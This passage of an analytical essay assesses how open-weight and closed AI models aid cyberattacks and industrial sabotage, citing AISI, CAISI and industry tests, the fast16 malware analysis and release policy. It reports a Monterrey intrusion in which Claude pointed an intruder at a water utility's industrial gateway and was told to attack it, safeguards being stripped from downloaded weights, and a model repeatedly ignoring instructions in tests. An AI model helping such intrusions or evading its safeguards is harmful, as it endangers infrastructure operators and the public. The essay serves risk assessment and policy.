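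Weights also become somewhat less useful to attackers as better models appear, because defenders can use the newer models to find and fix the vulnerabilities the older ones would have found. But old weights stay as capable as they were at release, and they remain dangerous to computers that no one updates. Attackers can also switch to the next open model, usually within months.

### How far open models trail closed ones

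Open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones, by an amount that depends on the measure. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

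In July, AISI estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which was released in June. The model performed about as well on the short tasks as models released four months before it, and about as well on simulated attacks as one released almost seven months before. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models were catching up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from December 2025 on general ability and from February 2026 on cyber skills. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the leading closed models in hacking than in general ability, the reverse of the pattern Epoch AI found.

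Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on those with private questions and by four to six months on those with public ones. Models may have seen public questions in training, so results on private tests are probably more trustworthy. Some security companies have rated open models higher than the government testers have. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

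A lag of several months matters most after closed models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Epoch AI's index places GLM-5.3, announced in August, level with closed models from January or February, before that jump, which suggests that it had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Lambert nevertheless thinks GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and Fasano and colleagues describe both models as able to build complete exploits on their own.

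### What open models can do in tests

In 2025, much of the evidence about open models and hacking came from exam-style tests. De Gregorio cites one by the US research organisation MITRE, in which the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions on offensive cyber operations. Answering such questions is much easier than breaking into a network, so the result was weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the model.

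By mid-2026, testers were asking models to carry out attacks. UK AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers that takes 32 steps to take over. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with an average of 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models succeeded in six and seven.

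The same assessment found a wider gap in writing exploits, which it tested on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On average, the best closed models managed to run code of their choice on 20 of them. Kimi K3 did so on none, but it made partial progress on many and scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. It completed three of the security research company Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a serious fault in any operation that depended on precision.

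These simulations overstate the models' abilities in some ways. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers have made sure that a route exists. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Many real organisations have systems like that.

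### Misuse so far

There is little public evidence that open weights have caused serious harm. The US government noted in 2024 that Llama 2 might have helped attackers steal employees' login details. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox AI, a system built for attacks and designed to run on private computers, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. Neither case shows an attack that the attackers could not have carried out without the model.

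The better-documented cases involve closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites Anthropic's reports on criminals who used its tools to direct break-ins and on the first spying campaign carried out largely by AI. Anthropic could describe these cases because the attackers used its service, where it could see what they did. Z.ai can't see what people do with a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server. Saxe thinks agents run privately could transform criminal hacking, partly because the model's developer can't see what they do.

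Lambert wrote in early October that little had visibly changed in the more than a month since the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights would have been more or less fine. A series of critical flaws in widely used software was then disclosed, in what some people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for the expensive changes software companies now faced. The disclosures are poor evidence about open weights in either direction, because security researchers found the most prominent flaws, in the programming language PHP, with models from OpenAI and Google.

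Lambert's observation is some evidence, because attackers turned Mirai and EternalBlue to new uses within weeks. But analysts recognised those tools by comparing code. An exploit written by a model need not resemble the model's other output, so investigators may be unable to tell that a model helped, let alone which one. The lack of reports of attackers using open weights is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of reports of them reusing Stuxnet's payload, whose code analysts know.

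### Marginal risk and the rules on release

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, assessed the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk that releasing them adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and existing tools. In the *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA found that no model, open or closed, then gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, since attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit and might not bother to learn new ones. It advised the government to keep monitoring open models and not to restrict them yet.

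That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but the part about cyberattacks is out of date. Metasploit offers exploits that somebody has already written, whereas GLM-5.3 wrote new ones for each Firefox release. There is little doubt now that released weights add risk beyond that of search engines and older tools, but it is unclear how much.

The answer still depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. Closed models may be more capable, but OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the ones that are best at finding and exploiting flaws. An open model adds little if a similar one is already available for download. But if every developer compares its model only with the last open release, each step looks small, and a series of them can lead to a model that nobody would have agreed to release in one go.

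Since 2024 governments have done little to restrict open release. President Trump cancelled the Biden order that led to the NTIA report in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. The same month, Özcan and colleagues reported no enforceable US rules aimed at such models and no targeted framework in Britain. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

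The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from many duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. De Gregorio sees a problem in defining open source for this exemption. A strict definition, which requires developers to share their training data, would exclude most open-weight models and might discourage releases, while a loose one could let some risky models escape scrutiny. The EU's voluntary code of practice concentrates on safeguards before release, because developers can do little afterwards.

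Developers have therefore made most of the decisions themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It also let selected security partners use the model first. This was better than releasing everything at once, but two weeks is enough only for defenders who can find a flaw, fix it and distribute the patch in that time. Users who download the weights can also remove the strengthened safeguards.

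Stricter rules in one country would have limited effect. The strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, and Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the US bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper alternatives. If American developers alone stopped releasing weights, attackers could still download GLM-5.3, and American companies would lose customers who want a model they can run themselves.

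Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which developers release a model more widely only if they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. De Gregorio prefers to restrict particular abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, and leave the rest of the model open. This would preserve more of the benefit, but it may not be technically possible, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skills as finding one to exploit it. Both proposals depend on testing models before release, and neither would affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

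## Can AI models supply what Stuxnet's would-be copiers lacked?

Someone who got hold of Stuxnet in 2010 and wanted to damage a different plant had to understand the code, know enough engineering to write a new attack, learn how the other plant worked, test the attack and get it into the plant. AI models can now do most of the work of understanding the code and a growing part of the engineering. They help less with the other steps, which depend on facts and equipment that an attacker has to get elsewhere.

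### How AI helped to explain fast16

The best-documented case of AI reading old sabotage code concerns fast16, Windows malware that altered the results of engineering simulations. A timestamp in the file dates it to 30 August 2005, when Stuxnet was also in development. Outsiders first learned the name in 2017, when the Shadow Brokers published a National Security Agency tool that contained it. That October somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, where nobody noticed it for two years.

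Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found the Fast16 sample in 2019. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, he and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, then spent years failing to work out what it did. Most human analysts took it for a Windows service with a rootkit attached. The important part was a set of 101 rules for finding and changing pieces of another program, which the analysts had to identify from the rules.

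In 2026 they tried AI models. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed when left to investigate alone, and the best attempt concluded that fast16 was a rootkit. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were far more useful when a person directed them. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, which reprints a later SentinelOne study, says the two models reduced three weeks of Kamluk's full-time work to eight to ten hours for a less experienced analyst. This comparison may overstate the models' contribution, because people who have already solved a problem know which questions to ask.

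Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk announced in April that fast16 corrupted high-precision calculations. It also spread across the local network to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), so an engineer who repeated a simulation on a colleague's computer would get the same wrong answer. But the researchers could only suggest three programs it might have targeted.

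A month later Eric Chien, who co-wrote Symantec's dossier on Stuxnet, and his colleague Vikram Thakur confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. They also found a second target, AUTODYN. Fast16 interfered only when these programs simulated the kind of explosion that sets off a nuclear weapon, and it made the pressure in the uranium core look too low. David Albright, the physicist whose institute had reviewed the centrifuge counts at Natanz, thinks a change of 1 to 5 percent would have looked normal to the engineers but still convinced them a design had failed. He believes the target was Iran, though he cannot exclude other countries. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American.

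AI therefore shortened the reading, but it took people with other knowledge to explain what the code was for, as it had with Stuxnet.

Models soon needed less direction. In July 2026 Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro turned the investigation into an eight-stage test for SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team. GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage, though it sometimes worked for a day or two without stopping. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all eight stages in each of its three runs, which is a small sample. In one run it proposed that fast16 was a harmless compatibility tool, because some of the rules also matched two unrelated engineering programs. It then checked what the rules would do to those programs, found that they produced only meaningless fragments, and dropped the idea. The researchers still had to point out serious mistakes and decide when the work was good enough. The models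 also received the published explanations at the sixth stage, after working through the earlier stages without them.

### Rebuilding source code from a binary

A would-be copier of Stuxnet would want source code to modify, not just an explanation. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the security company Intezer had AI agents rebuild the source code of three programs: Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a backdoor that Cisco's researchers link to the Turla spying group. GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work on the backdoor, with help from the open-weight Kimi K3.

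The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code for the backdoor. Intezer compiled the code and compared the result with the original using a standard tool, which matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and scored the two programs as 92.8 percent similar. Programs with the same structure can behave differently, so Intezer also compared the functions one by one. The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for the team to add a feature, while the rebuilt Finder still had gaps. These results make it more plausible that AI helped with the Stuxnet reconstruction of September 2026, although they are not evidence about that case.

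Models' ability to reverse-engineer software has improved quickly. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test for which experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs, so that no model could have seen the source code, and turned them into 262 binaries with protections against analysis. In August, the best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 31.5 percent. According to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI was reporting by October that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88 percent at the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 55.9 percent, well above the August figure, so part of the apparent jump probably comes from OpenAI running the test differently. The improvement is large compared with either figure.

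Open models can do some of this reading too. Twinkle, an AI agent running on GLM-5.2, wrote *CVE-2010-2568*, a post on the security researcher Matt Suiche's blog. It searched leaked Windows 2000 source code for Stuxnet's shortcut flaw without refusing, and found the relevant passages in one pass. But the prompt included the flaw's catalogue number, and people had been writing about the flaw for sixteen years. The post is good evidence that GLM-5.2 does such work on request, but weak evidence of how well it would do on an unknown flaw.

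AI's ability to read code changes fairly little for Stuxnet itself, because Symantec and Langner had explained most of the worm's methods by the end of 2013. It matters more for code that nobody has explained yet, and for people who could not have followed the published explanations. AI would not by itself decrypt a payload encrypted the way Gauss's was.

### Attacking simulated plants

AISI also has a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, which takes an attacker seven steps to complete. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. Claude Mythos Preview did not complete the network in April either. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck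 among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

By May a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, according to the AI Security Institute. That is a big change in about three months. However, the network has no defenders, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside it.

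Other tests support the same conclusion. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues entered an AI agent in Dragos's 48-hour industrial security contest in 2025, and it ranked in the top ten among more than 1,000 teams (*Cybersecurity AI in OT*, 2025). Jones reported in September 2026 that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against PLCs that water utilities use (*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, 2026).

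*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, run by the security company Frenos. Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about a target and had them put together the steps of an attack on it. Three succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered leading models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, thinks better supporting software would have raised the scores.

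Frenos benefits when plant owners worry, but the test's design is a more important limitation. The models only had to produce plans, and the researchers gave them the kind of information about the target that Stuxnet's makers spent years collecting. The scores therefore measure how well a model reasons about an industrial system after someone else has gathered the intelligence. The models also didn't have to wear out a machine slowly without its operators noticing, which was the hard part at Natanz.

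### Can AI teach practical skill?

Tests on simulated networks cannot show whether AI gives people tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice. No public trial has measured this for industrial equipment. The closest comparison is laboratory biology, where people also learn much of the work by doing it.

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use AI models. Over eight weeks the participants tried five tasks that together resembled a standard virology procedure, and the judges did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, but none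 of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial could hardly have detected an effect on completing it. The models it used are also more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to the most that AI could do now.

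The results were very different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. AI seems to help much more with tasks where the answer is text or a number than with tasks that require manual skill.

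Sabotaging a plant involves both computer work and hands-on knowledge of equipment. An attacker's engineers would spend most of their time at a screen, writing controller code and choosing settings, and AI helps most with that work. Judging how much strain a worn pump or a rotor will take depends more on hands-on experience, as laboratory work does. A model can repeat what engineers have written about it, but Iran's long trouble with its centrifuges suggests that they leave a lot out.

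### Facts about one particular plant

A model has no information about which valve in a private plant is connected to which controller unless somebody has published it or gives it to the model. An attacker who asks for such details may get only made-up ones, like those in ZionSiphon.

An intrusion in Mexico is the clearest public case of AI leading an attacker to target a plant. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into nine government bodies and took large amounts of data, using Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes what Dragos found at one victim, the water utility in Monterrey. The intruder had been looking for data to steal, but Claude identified the gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target, and the intruder told it to attack.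 The attempt failed because the utility had sensible passwords, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder saw anything beyond the gateway.

Any control engineer would recognise an industrial gateway, and recognising it doesn't tell anyone which settings would wreck a pump. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that the model supplied exactly the knowledge that has kept such attacks rare. The case is still worrying, because a model's explanation of what was on the network led a thief who had come for data to attack a water utility. AI may lead more people to try to attack plants even if it does little for their chances of success.

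In another attack this year, an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Profero, the firm that handled the response, blamed an Iranian state-directed group. The intruder evidently understood refrigeration, and the published account does not mention AI. But how refrigeration works is general engineering knowledge, which models can explain. Kaspersky's researchers, who called many recent attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy", think that companies are feeding such knowledge to public AI models and that attackers will eventually benefit. That benefit would depend on whether developers train on their customers' conversations.

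Attackers can also steal facts about a plant. Since at least March 2026, US agencies have been tracking a group that they believe has links to Iran. The group reached controllers in water systems and in energy and government facilities, copied project files and changed the readings that operators saw. Project files describe how engineers have set up a controller, which is close to what Stuxnet's makers needed from Natanz. A model could help an intruder understand the files quickly, but the files do not record how the machinery behaves under stress or what the staff do when something looks odd.

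### A place to test and a way in

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude imitate attacks on a realistic physical model of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could see what their monitoring missed and check whether their fixes worked. The laboratory runs that equipment for the federal cybersecurity agency, but an attacker with the same AI model would have to build or borrow a plant to practise on.

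An attacker could ask an AI model to write a simulation instead. The simulation would catch programming errors, as the Siemens simulator did for IRONGATE's author, but its predictions about physical damage would be only as accurate as the measurements it was based on. If Albright is right about fast16, engineers can draw the wrong conclusion from a simulation that is off by a few percent and never suspect the error. An attacker could make the same kind of mistake with a home-made simulation, even if nobody had tampered with it.

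AI has made the most progress on moving through ordinary company networks, which an attacker often has to cross before reaching a plant. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on AISI's hardest simulated network, which belongs to an invented research company and contains no industrial equipment. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weak route planted for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra attempt at about $168.

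Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They began roughly where an attacker would be after getting in. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do.

Attackers still have to get their malware into the target. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42 analysed 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that only 12, about 3 percent, had reached computers in real use. That share could be misleading, because Unit 42 could count only malware it could link to AI, and a careful attacker might leave no such trace. A model can help an attacker find a suitable contractor, but at a plant with no outside connection, a person still has to carry the software inside, as a Dutch spy or an unwitting contractor did at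 Natanz.

A model doesn't supply a motive either, and it can make sabotage less attractive by making other attacks more profitable. In the invented example of a gang extorting a water company, threatening the pumps was worth an expected $600,000, and ordinary ransomware brought an expected profit of $80,000. Suppose AI doubled the chance that ransomware pays, from 10 to 20 percent, but didn't help with the threat to the pumps. The profit from ransomware would rise to $180,000, so threatening the pumps would be more profitable only if adapting and deploying Stuxnet's code cost less than $420,000, down from $520,000. AI would therefore have to cut that cost by more than if ransomware profits hadn't changed. This reasoning doesn't apply to a government or terrorist group that wants the damage itself.

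### Would a rented or stolen model do as well?

Attackers do not need open weights to use AI. The intruder in Mexico rented closed models through their developers' ordinary services, and for now closed models are stronger. The three models that did best in Frenos's test must have been closed, since no open model scored above 36.2 percent. On the fast16 test, SentinelLABS gave GLM-5.2 a single run with a $100 budget. The model accidentally deleted 113 functions from its own work, restored them and produced a decent attempt at the first stage. SentinelLABS warned that one run does not characterise a model, but saw nothing to support claims that GLM-5.2 matched the models that finished.

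AISI tested the two Astra models without the safeguards that come with a rented model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards than the version it reserves for approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. An attack on a plant would probably take weeks of requests, which would give a developer more chances to notice than a single question would. But safeguards did not stop the Monterrey intruder from using Claude against the gateway.

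How much the safeguards matter depends on the request. A maintenance engineer and a saboteur might ask the same question about how a pump fails, and a developer that refused to answer it would lose the engineers as customers. A hosted model may therefore be good enough for an attacker who wants to learn about equipment. A request to write an exploit is easier to recognise and refuse, so an open model is more useful to an attacker for that task.

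Stolen weights would combine a closed model's ability with an open model's privacy, if the thief had the data-centre chips to run them. The thief could also publish them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Stealing a leading developer's best model would be much harder, and a foreign intelligence service would be the most likely to manage it. Such a service could also hire control engineers and build a test bed, so it would gain less from the model than a small group would.

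A small group can realistically either rent a closed model or download an open one, and the difference in ability may not last. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, one could match GPT-6 Astra (available by early October 2026) in the first half of 2027. Attackers could then use it to cross a network like Zero Energy without a developer being able to see what they were doing.
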